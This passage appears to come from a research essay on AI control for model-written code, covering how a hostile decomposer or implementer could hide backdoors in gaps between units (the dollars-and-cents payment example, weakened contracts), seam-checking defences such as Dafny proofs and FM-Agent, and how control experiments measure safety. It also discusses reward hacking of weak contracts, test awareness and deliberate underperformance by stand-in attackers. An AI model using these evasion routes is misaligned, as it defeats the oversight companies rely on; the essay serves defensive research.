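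CREED correctly explained 39 of 50 recent vulnerabilities. Most were errors of meaning, such as a missing permission check, rather than simple memory faults. It averaged 7.9 findings for each known vulnerability it explained, though some of the others may also have been real problems. Many findings are conditional, so someone has to check the surrounding code to see whether the condition can occur. For "decide", a useful finding would be that the function approves far too much if its input is in dollars. The reviewer couldn't settle this from "decide" alone but could pass it to whoever checks the seam. This reply assumes that such a person exists and has time for the list, and that a method that works on accidental flaws will also work on gaps that a model chose deliberately.

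Isolation may also prevent the implementers from carrying out a hidden aim. For an attack that spans several units, each implementer would have to guess what the others were writing, and Chacón Sartori's instances often failed at this even when they were supposed to produce working code together. This is a good reason to expect isolation to limit hostile implementers who receive only a trusted decomposer's descriptions, but there is less reason to expect it to limit a hostile decomposer, which has already seen the whole task. The two implementers in the payments example only need to follow their descriptions, without sharing an aim or even knowing that there is one.

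Isolation can even make matters worse when the implementers are trusted, because an honest implementer that sees only the description of "decide" has no reason to ask why its limit is in cents. A company should therefore probably show trusted implementers the full task and the other descriptions, and withhold information only from untrusted ones.

The strongest reply is that people can inspect the plan, which describes both sides of every interface between units. A reader who compares the two payment descriptions will see "US dollars" in one and "cents" in the other. The company can also reject any plan that doesn't state the unit of measurement for every amount, without deciding whether the omission was deliberate. This rule should add little burden to honest work, since fuller descriptions help honest implementers too.

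This reply assumes that the plan states every fact the seams depend on, or that the reader will notice when it doesn't. Missing units of measurement are easy to look for because the company knows in advance that amounts need them. A missing rule about duplicate invoices is harder to spot, and the reader may not know that some later function depends on a result never being negative. The pessimistic argument also makes a questionable assumption, that reviewers stay inside the units the decomposer gave them. A company can instead make someone responsible for each seam, and someone else responsible for comparing the joined program with the original task. A hostile decomposer would then have to get a gap past people who were looking for one. But whoever makes that comparison has to understand the whole program, and the company divided the task partly to avoid needing such a person.

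## Checking the seams between units

If a company can split the comparison into smaller jobs, no one person needs to understand the whole program. The main options, roughly from weakest to strongest, are to give reviewers more context, test the joined program, fix the contracts, compare two independent plans, and prove that the units fit together. Each checks something slightly different, so a company can use several at once.

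### Giving reviewers the task and the neighbouring units

A reviewer who has only one unit and its description can't check a seam. The company can also give the reviewer the original task, the code that calls the unit and the code that the unit calls. The reviewer of "decide" would then learn that the amount arrives from "convert" in dollars and that the company's limit is $1,000, so comparing the amount with 100,000 must be wrong. Extra context also helped in other settings. OpenAI's reviewer caught more critical problems when it could read the whole repository, and most models solved more of the divided mathematics problems when every stage was given the original problem.

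The main drawback of checking the seams is the extra reading time. If ten reviewers each read a different unit in a chain of ten, they read ten units in total. If each also reads the neighbouring units, the total rises to 28. If every unit shares data with every other, each reviewer has to read all ten, for a total of 100.

Reviewers can still miss some mismatches. Suppose the plan puts two small units between "convert" and "decide", one that rounds the amount and one that records it, and neither description mentions dollars or cents. No reviewer sees both ends of the mismatch. Even a reviewer who sees both ends may concentrate on the code and never compare them. Requiring each reviewer to write down what one side of a seam guarantees and what the other side assumes would help. If the reviewer can't state one of these, the description is incomplete and the plan should go back for revision.

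### Testing the joined program

The company can also run the whole program and compare its outputs with results worked out from the original task. Whoever writes these tests should have read the task but not the plan, because tests based on the plan will share its omissions. For example, tests based on the company's requirements should submit the same invoice twice, but tests based on a plan that never mentions invoices probably won't.

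Independent tests can catch faults that a code generator's own checks miss. *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation* (2025) describes a prototype that generates code through Dafny. The prototype settled on a solution for 144 of 164 standard programming tasks, and 17 of those solutions failed at least one test that came with the tasks.

These tests are easy to rerun after every change, but someone has to work out the right answers first. Sometimes an established program can supply them. Bespoke OLAP, which used a coding model to write a set of database query engines, compared their results with those of an existing database, DuckDB. Ding and colleagues later found 19 more bugs in the engines, seven of which made queries return wrong results. Even with a good source of right answers, the tests only check the inputs that somebody tries, which is a serious limitation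 against backdoors.

### Taking the contracts away from the decomposer

A trusted party can write the boundaries and contracts, or approve the ones an untrusted decomposer proposes. This party needs the original task and the full plan to check that every requirement appears in some contract and that each unit guarantees what the next one needs. The company then freezes the contracts so that no implementer can change them.

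Writing precise requirements is difficult, skilled work. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes an extreme example from mathematics, in which a team of experts spent a month just translating the statement of one theorem into a form that a computer could check. A payment limit is far simpler to specify, but a business system has many requirements that nobody has written down.

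Software can enforce the freeze. *AxDafny* compares the contracts in a model's finished file with the originals and rejects the file if any original precondition or postcondition is missing. It also rejects statements that make the verifier accept something without proof. It allows new clauses because helper functions need their own contracts. With a hostile implementer, the company should require each original contract to stay unchanged, since an extra precondition can weaken it. If an implementer could add "the amount is below 1,000" to the preconditions of "decide", the function could do anything with larger payments and still meet its contract.

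Fixing the contracts doesn't help with requirements that the trusted party forgets. This is especially worrying when a trusted model approves a stronger model's plan, because the trusted model may check everything in the plan but not whether anything is missing.

### Comparing two independent plans

To find missing requirements, the company can have a second model divide the task without seeing the first plan, then compare the two plans' requirements for the program as a whole. If only the second plan includes a requirement that the program never pay an invoice twice, the company should check its original task to see whether the first plan left something out. Comparing the units themselves is less useful, because there are many sound ways to divide a program and the units will rarely match. For example, one plan might use dollars throughout and the other cents, and either would work.

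The company could also have both plans implemented, run the two programs on the same inputs and investigate any difference. This avoids having to work out the right answers in advance, but the program has to be written twice.

This method misses whatever both plans leave out. There is little direct evidence on how often both would leave out the same thing, but models don't all fail at the same things. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on DafnyBench, where a model has to restore the missing proof steps in 782 programs. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, failed on about 11% of the programs. For about 70% of those, at least one other model succeeded.

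A second plan would probably catch less than 70% of omissions. That figure combines the successes of several other models, and failing to finish a proof is different from forgetting a requirement. A hostile decomposer would also have reason to leave out requirements that the second model would probably overlook. The second model should at least be trusted, because two calls to the same untrusted model could leave out the same requirement on purpose.

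### Proving that the units fit

A proof can cover every input, including those nobody would think to test. The company supplies the code and a formal contract for each unit. A verifier checks that each unit meets its contract and that every call meets the precondition of the unit being called, so the proof for each seam succeeds or fails at a specific line of code.

Here is the dollars-and-cents program in Dafny, where "requires" introduces a precondition and "ensures" a postcondition. Dollars(p) is the true value of payment p in whole dollars. The excerpt leaves out the definitions of Payment and Dollars and the code inside the first two units.

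```
method Convert(p: Payment) returns (amount: int)
  ensures amount == Dollars(p)

method Decide(ghost p: Payment, amount: int) returns (answer: string)
  requires amount == 100 * Dollars(p)
  ensures answer == (if Dollars(p) < 1000 then "approve" else "hold")

method Pay(p: Payment) returns (answer: string)
  ensures answer == (if Dollars(p) < 1000 then "approve" else "hold")
{
  var amount := Convert(p);
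  answer := Decide(p, amount);     // the proof fails here
}
```

"Convert" and "Decide" both meet their contracts. After the call to "Convert", the verifier can assume that amount = Dollars(p). Before the call to "Decide", it has to prove that amount = 100 × Dollars(p). Both equations can be true only if the payment is zero, so Dafny rejects the call to "Decide" and reports that it couldn't prove the precondition. If the programmer passes 100 * amount instead, the proof succeeds.

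The word "ghost" marks information that exists only for the proof. Dafny removes it before the program runs, and the running code can't use it. The contract of "Decide" can therefore refer to the payment while the company still hides the account number from the function.

Formal proofs have traditionally taken too much work for most software. *DafnyBench* (2024) estimates that people can easily spend over ten times as much effort verifying a program as writing it. Ding and colleagues cite a cluster-management controller that took about two and a half person-months to write and verify. Models could reduce this work by replacing formal proof with less rigorous reasoning or by writing the formal proofs themselves.

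### FM-Agent

Ding and colleagues' FM-Agent uses a language model to write contracts in ordinary English and to check code against them. This makes it practical for large programs that have no formal contracts, but it is less rigorous than a proof.

FM-Agent begins by mapping which functions call which. It then works downward from the program's entry points, so that it usually writes a function's contract after those of its callers. For each function, the model reads the code, relevant documentation and what the callers expect. The values a caller passes suggest what the function may assume, and what the caller does with the result suggests what the function must guarantee. If a function has n callers, the basic rule for combining their expectations is

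P = P₁ ∨ … ∨ Pₙ and Q = Q₁ ∧ … ∧ Qₙ

where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The function must handle whatever any of its callers might send, and its result must satisfy all of them.

Basing a function's contract on its callers keeps the function's own bugs out of the contract. For example, Claude wrote a C compiler with a function that recognises reserved words. To save time, the function immediately rejects any word that doesn't start with one of 16 characters, so it wrongly rejects the reserved word "nullptr". When a model wrote a contract from the function's code alone, it treated this rejection as correct. The contract based on the callers required the function to recognise every reserved word, which exposed the bug.

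Next, FM-Agent checks each function separately. Starting from the precondition, the model works out what must be true after each block of code. If the facts at the end don't imply the postcondition, FM-Agent records a possible bug. It assumes that each function's callees do what the caller expects, so it can check many functions at once.

Finally, FM-Agent tries to trigger each possible bug by running the whole program on an input designed for the purpose. It reports the bug only if one of up to ten attempts succeeds. This removes many false alarms, but also any real bug that the model can't trigger.

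Ding and colleagues ran FM-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on four systems that coding agents had written:

| System | Type | Lines of code | Functions | New bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | C compiler | 143,000 | 4,957 | 339 |
| VibeTensor | Machine-learning framework | 108,000 | 3,031 | 141 |
| VibeOS | Operating system | 15,000 | 452 | 23 |
| Bespoke OLAP | Database query engines | 11,000 | 109 | 19 |
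| Total | | 277,000 | 8,549 | 522 |

The whole analysis took about two days and 3.4 billion tokens, or roughly 12,000 tokens per line of code. Later runs should take less time and fewer tokens, because FM-Agent can check only the functions affected by a change, including callers of any function whose contract has changed. Earlier checks had missed the bugs. VibeTensor's developers, for instance, had used hundreds of tests, a comparison with an established framework and code review by several agents.

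A simpler version of FM-Agent found 57 bugs in the compiler, compared with 339 for the full system. The simpler version wrote contracts from each function's own code and asked the model directly whether the code met them. Ding and colleagues removed both the callers' expectations and the step-by-step reasoning, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. The result is consistent with the advice to show reviewers the neighbouring units.

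FM-Agent would have a good chance of finding the dollars-and-cents fault. "Pay" passes dollars to "Decide", so the contract for "Decide" should specify that it receives dollars. If the documentation gives the $1,000 limit, code that approves anything below 100,000 would violate that contract.

FM-Agent is less suitable when the decomposer may be hostile. It infers what the developer wanted from a function's callers, but a hostile model may have planned or written those callers. If a caller expects an exception for account 4471, the function's contract may include one. Entry functions have no callers, so their contracts depend on the documentation and the code. A company should therefore write the documentation from its original task and not accept the untrusted model's account of what the program is for.

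FM-Agent also can't prove that a program has no bugs, because the model's reasoning may be wrong. It handles only code that runs in sequence, so it wouldn't cover an administrator changing the approval limit while another unit is using it.

### Letting an untrusted model supply the proof

Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, take the more rigorous route. They borrow a framework from complexity theory in which a powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier doesn't have to trust the prover, and the method needs two properties:

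- **Completeness:** for every true claim, some prover can make the verifier accept with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
- **Soundness:** for every false claim, no prover can make the verifier accept with probability greater than ε_s.

ε_c and ε_s are small error probabilities. In one example, the prover claims that two networks have different structures. The verifier secretly picks one, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which network it was. If the structures are the same, the prover can only guess, so its chance of answering all 24 independent questions correctly is 1 in 2²⁴, or about 1 in 17 million.

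Soundness makes this useful for control because it applies to every prover, including a hostile one. The company doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the proof, as long as it trusts the checker and understands the claim.

Shu and colleagues apply the same separation to small software components. The checker publishes the data types and contracts, which the model can't change, and the model submits one file of Dafny code that implements them. The checker then does the following:

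1. It rejects forbidden constructs, such as unproved assumptions and code from outside the file.
2. It joins the file to the published contracts and has Dafny verify the result.
3. It compiles the verified program and runs it on fixed examples.

The checker accepts the component only if Dafny reports no errors and the examples give the right results. In one task, a booking system must accept a request exactly when no slot would exceed its capacity, and otherwise leave every slot unchanged. The contract therefore rules out partial bookings. These tasks use no random questioning, so soundness depends on Dafny working correctly and on the checker blocking every way to bypass it.

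In factored decomposition, the company or a trusted decomposer could write the contracts, and an untrusted implementer could supply the code and a proof that it meets them. The company would reject code without a valid proof, so a model that couldn't prove its work would waste time but wouldn't get unchecked code into the program. Shu and colleagues tested 24 tasks, eight of them in Dafny, using three kinds of formal checker. Claude 5 Sonnet completed 19 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 14 and Kimi K3 completed three.

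### How often models can write the proofs

Success depends heavily on what the model has to write. On DafnyBench, which asks only for missing proof steps, the best single model's score rose from about 68% (Claude 3 Opus, June 2024) to about 89% (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025). At least one of the models that Bursuc and colleagues tested succeeded on 97% of the programs. Writing the code as well is usually harder:

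| Test | What the model writes | System | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Missing proof steps | Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% |
| DafnyBench | Missing proof steps | AxDafny with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.7% |
| 2,334 Dafny tasks from Bursuc and colleagues | Code and proof | Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% |
| AlgoVeri, a set of classical algorithms | Code and proof | GPT-5.6 Sol, tested by Shu and colleagues | 84.4% |
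| 250 competition problems | Code and proof | AxDafny | 56.4% |
| 16 Dafny tasks from Shu and colleagues | Code and proof | GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% |

These figures don't form a ranking, because the tasks and the number of attempts differ. Shu and colleagues also chose problems that at least one weaker model had failed and allowed only ten minutes for each. AxDafny solved 75% of the easy competition problems and 28% of the hard ones.

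GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% of the competition problems in a single attempt, while AxDafny solved 56.4% by returning the verifier's errors to the model and letting it try again, up to 20 times. Extra attempts can help a faulty program get past imperfect tests, but not past a sound verifier if the contract includes every requirement.

In all of these tests, someone else had already written the contracts. On DafnyCOMP, where models had to write contracts that fit together, the best model succeeded on only 2% of the chains. So the current evidence is much more encouraging for an untrusted implementer that works from fixed contracts than for a decomposer that has to write them.

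### What an incomplete contract lets through

A proof covers only the conditions written in the contract. Suppose an untrusted decomposer writes all the contracts in the payments example. Its contract for "Decide" has no precondition and guarantees only that the unit approves amounts below 100,000 and holds the rest. Its contract for "Pay" guarantees only that the answer is "approve" or "hold". Every unit would meet its contract, so Dafny would verify the whole program without an error, but the program would still approve a payment of $5,000.

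Models can learn to use such gaps without any hostile aim. *Automating Formal Verification* describes training models by rewarding Dafny programs that passed verification. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some programs met weak contracts without solving the intended problem, because meeting the contract was sometimes easier than writing the right program. Removing tasks with weak contracts reduced this behavior, but someone had to identify those tasks first.

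Weak contracts also appear in carefully built benchmarks. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and judged that about 9% of the contracts were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. In a separate experiment, giving models a plain-language description of the task along with the formal contract didn't significantly improve the success rate, perhaps because the verifier checks only the contract, so a solution gets no extra credit for also doing what the user wants.

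A correct contract can still leave out something important. AxDafny produced verified programs for 127 of the easy and medium competition problems, but only 38 of them passed the original tests. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, because the contracts specified the right answers but did not limit resource use. Some of the slowness came from translating Dafny into Python. Even so, the tests revealed a failure that the proofs did not cover, so testing the joined program is worthwhile even after a successful proof.

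To close the gap in the payments example, the company could write only the contract for "Pay" and leave the others to the untrusted decomposer. Its contract would require "Pay" to approve exactly those payments below $1,000. Dafny would then fail to prove that "Pay" holds payments from $1,000 to $99,999, and would reject the program. The decomposer could weaken the inner contracts so that proofs fail and the company loses useful work, but it couldn't get a program that violates the company's contract past Dafny.

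Someone still has to check that the outer contract is complete. The one for "Pay" doesn't cover duplicate invoices, so a program that paid the same invoice twice could satisfy it. But people can compare this one contract with the original task without reading the code or knowing how the decomposer divided it.

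## What tests of these protocols can show

To learn how often a protocol would stop a hostile model, testers have to run it against attempts at sabotage. They measure safety as the share of attempted backdoors that fail to get into the finished code. They also measure usefulness, which is the share of tasks for which the protocol delivers a working program when the untrusted model behaves honestly.

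### Why a test needs both numbers

A protocol can let no backdoors through by rejecting every change, or lose no working code by accepting every change, so either measure alone is easy to make perfect. Some real tools come close to these extremes. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) classified 42 model-written programs by hand and found 21 vulnerable. Llama 3.3 70B flagged all 42 programs, while CodeQL raised no false alarms but found only 2 of the 21 vulnerable programs.

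The table uses the invented figures from the payments example, where 90% of the untrusted model's programs work and 60% of the trusted model's do.

| Procedure | Backdoors that get through | Programs that work |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 0% | 0% |
| Accept everything | 100% | 90% |
| The trusted model writes everything | 0% | 60% |
| The trusted model edits everything | 25% | 80% |
| The trusted model edits the most suspicious tenth | 40% | 89% |
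| People read the top 200 of 10,000 changes and the trusted model edits the next 800 | 31% | 89.2% |

The last procedure beats editing the most suspicious tenth on both counts, though it also uses 200 audits.

A protocol should also do better than assigning tasks to the two models at random and checking nothing. To let through only 31% of backdoors this way, the company would have to give 69% of the tasks to the trusted model, and only about 69% of the programs would work. With the last procedure in the table, the share of working programs is 20 percentage points higher. Tests of factored decomposition should also include a comparison with the untrusted model writing whole programs, because dividing a task can itself lower the success rate.

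Researchers usually measure safety in runs where the untrusted model attacks and usefulness in runs where it works honestly. The protocol must use the same threshold and audit budget in both, and receive no information about which kind of run it is in. Otherwise a developer could report the safety of a strict protocol next to the usefulness of a lax one.

Researchers testing trusted editing also need to run the functional and security tests on the same edited program, because broken code can look secure. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) count a program as a success only if it passes both sets of tests.

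Scoring security and functionality separately can hide a lot of damage. Dai and colleagues tested PromSec, which repeatedly rewrites the prompt until a scanner finds nothing wrong with the code. With GPT-3.5 on one benchmark, PromSec raised the share of programs that passed the scanner Bandit from 75% to 85%. But the share that passed all their functional tests fell from 51% to 32%, and the share that passed both these tests and three scanners fell from 32% to 24%. The researchers then inspected programs that PromSec and three similar methods had made secure but useless. Each method had simply removed code in 60% to 92% of its cases. The models are old, but trusted editing carries the same risk.

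### Why researchers tell a model to attack

Researchers can't test a protocol just by watching a real untrusted model, because they don't know how often it inserts backdoors, and it may never do so. Even if a hostile model backdoored one change in 1,000, a company would have to watch about 300,000 changes to get 300 backdoored ones, and it wouldn't know which they were.

Researchers test these protocols by telling a capable model to insert backdoors in programming tasks, so that it stands in for a hostile one. Every attack run then contains an attempt, and the researchers know what to look for when they score the result. Programming tasks are convenient because automatic tests can also check whether each program works. In these experiments, a trusted model combined with a small audit budget has generally stopped many more backdoors than simple precautions do, though not all, while keeping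 much of the untrusted model's usefulness.

The chance that a given change brings a backdoor into the company's code is the chance that the model attempts one multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. These experiments estimate only the second factor. There is no good way to estimate the first, because the science of measuring a model's propensities (what it tends to do, as opposed to what it can do) is not fully mature, according to Casper and Mindermann. A safety score of 90% therefore means that about one attempt in ten would succeed if the attempts were like those in the test, not that the company has a 10% chance of being sabotaged.

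### How far the results carry over

The stand-in is a model that exists today, and a later one may write subtler backdoors or judge better which ones a monitor would miss. The worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, as Casper and Mindermann note, so most risk assessments tend to underestimate the worst case. A company should repeat the test with each new untrusted model. But if a stand-in fails to beat the protocol, the testers still have to ask whether it couldn't do better or wasn't trying.

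The tasks are also easier to check than most real work, because short programming problems have clear specifications and fairly thorough tests. In a large codebase, a monitor has less to check the code against, and researchers have more trouble deciding whether a program works.

Tests can miss errors even in short programs. Liang and colleagues showed models some of the tests for small Python functions and hid the others. Of the programs that passed every visible test, between 5.6% and 18.8% failed at least one hidden test, depending on how the models had used the visible ones. The researchers warn that their results may not carry over to whole repositories. The same is true of AI control experiments on similar problems, and their safety scores are probably too optimistic for a codebase with many more places to hide a backdoor.

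Models may also recognise that they are in a test. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Claude 4.6, the model often stated that it was being evaluated. According to Casper and Mindermann, Apollo concluded that its tests couldn't provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned.

Control experiments are less exposed to this problem than tests of alignment, because they don't rely on the model revealing its intentions. The stand-in has instructions to attack, so it doesn't matter much if it knows why. But a stand-in that knew why and was itself hostile could attack badly on purpose and make a weak protocol look strong. The trusted model could also distort the result without any bad intent, because it may look harder for backdoors when it recognises a typical test problem than it would in ordinary code changes.

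*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a model that works out it is being tested and adopts one strategy for the whole evaluation. Every result then depends on that single choice, which limits what the trials can reveal about the model, however many are run. Casper and Mindermann suggest removing the cues that let a model recognise a test and watching for suspicious behaviour during it. In a control test, removing cues could mean mixing the backdoored programs into a stream of real changes.

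### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a protocol stops every backdoor in a test. If its true miss rate is p and the n attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*CORE-RL* (2026) uses the same formula to certify the reliability of automated controllers. For large n, the result is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

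| Attempts, with no misses | Miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A protocol that catches all 100 attempts in a test could still plausibly have a miss rate as high as about 3%. At that rate, a model that made ten independent attempts would have about a 26% chance of getting at least one through. If the protocol misses one of the 100, the highest plausible rate rises to about 4.7%. Control experiments should therefore report an upper bound on the miss rate, even when they observe no misses. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites medical researchers who recommend this for complications that haven't been observed, since seeing none doesn't show that the risk is zero.

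Repeated attempts at the same task usually aren't independent, so a large number of runs can be misleading. Liang and colleagues collected 2,705 runs, but these covered only 31 tasks, and they treat the tasks as their sample. None of their main comparisons was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Suppose a control test makes ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and on each task the protocol stops either all ten or none. The 300 attempts then give only as much information as 30 independent ones. Even if the protocol stops every attempt, a miss rate as high as 9.5% is still plausible, compared with 1% if all 300 were independent.

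Readers can't always make this correction from published results. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited zero or near-zero results that AI developers reported. The OpenAI result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, and Google allowed between 5 and 30 attempts in its Gemini report, depending on the task. According to the audit, readers also can't interpret a reported 0% without the number of trials and the rounding rule. One miss in 300 would appear as 0% if the developer rounded to a whole number.

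All these bounds also assume that future attempts resemble the tested ones, which may not be true of a hostile model that chooses when to attack.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

Safety scores can also be too high if researchers count a rejection for the wrong reason as a catch. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), automated reviewers often rejected a dangerous change for an unrelated problem. In one case, a change lacked an ownership check, which let a user of one project reach another project's data. The reviewer blocked the change but complained about how it displayed secrets.

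Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of 89 harmful pull requests and 50 sound ones from 44 repositories. For each harmful one, they wrote down in advance which flaw a reviewer should find and what evidence in the code would establish it. They could then score separately whether a reviewer blocked the change and whether it named the real flaw. They also built a reviewer, PRGuard, which first proposes a specific flaw and then checks it against the rest of the repository. On 31 of the harmful pull requests, they compared PRGuard, running on a DeepSeek model, with CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer.

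| Harmful pull requests | CodeRabbit blocked | CodeRabbit named the flaw | PRGuard blocked | PRGuard named the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 | 24 | 16 | 22 | 22 |
| The 14 in which a necessary check was missing | 9 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| The 12 with newly discovered flaws | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |

CodeRabbit caught 77% of the harmful changes if every block counts as a catch, but 52% if only correctly explained blocks count. For missing checks, the stricter count lowers the figure from 64% to 21%.

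How much this inflates measured safety depends on what happens after a block. If the company discards the change, the block prevents the harm, whatever the reviewer's reason for it. But a company that wants the feature will normally send the change back, and the author will fix the problem the reviewer named. The corrected version may pass with the real flaw still in it. A block that depends on an unrelated mistake is also partly luck, and a hostile model could avoid it by making no other mistakes.

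An auditor can give code a high suspicion score because of an ordinary bug and stop reading before finding the backdoor. Experimenters should therefore count a backdoor as caught only if the auditor identifies it or the final code no longer contains it.

The comparison between the two reviewers is weaker than the table suggests. PRGuard, running on a different model, had discovered the 12 new flaws, so those cases favour it. On the other 19, each reviewer named 12 flaws, and CodeRabbit blocked 14 changes. Only two of CodeRabbit's eight wrongly explained blocks came from those 19, so the gap between the changes it blocked (77%) and those it correctly explained (52%) is real but may be larger than usual. The scores also come from single runs, and when the researchers reran PRGuard on 44 other harmful pull requests, its verdict changed on 11. Most of the flaws were real mistakes or reconstructions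 of them, and none was a backdoor written by a hostile model.

The benchmark includes 50 sound pull requests so that a reviewer can't do well by blocking everything. PRGuard blocked 4 of them. At that rate it would block about 800 of the payments company's 10,000 changes, four times as many as people can read, though it may block a smaller share of ordinary changes than of these security patches. CodeRabbit blocked none of the six sound pull requests that Chen and colleagues gave it, but with so few trials its actual rate of false alarms could be as high as 39%.

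CodeRabbit named the flaw in 16 of the 24 cases where the evidence was in the files that the pull request changed, but in none of the seven where it was elsewhere. Full access to the repository may not solve this. Chen and colleagues gave a Codex agent free access on three especially difficult cases of this kind, running each twice. It blocked the change in four of the six runs but never named the flaw. Experiments on short, self-contained programs can't reveal this weakness because the reviewer already has all the code.
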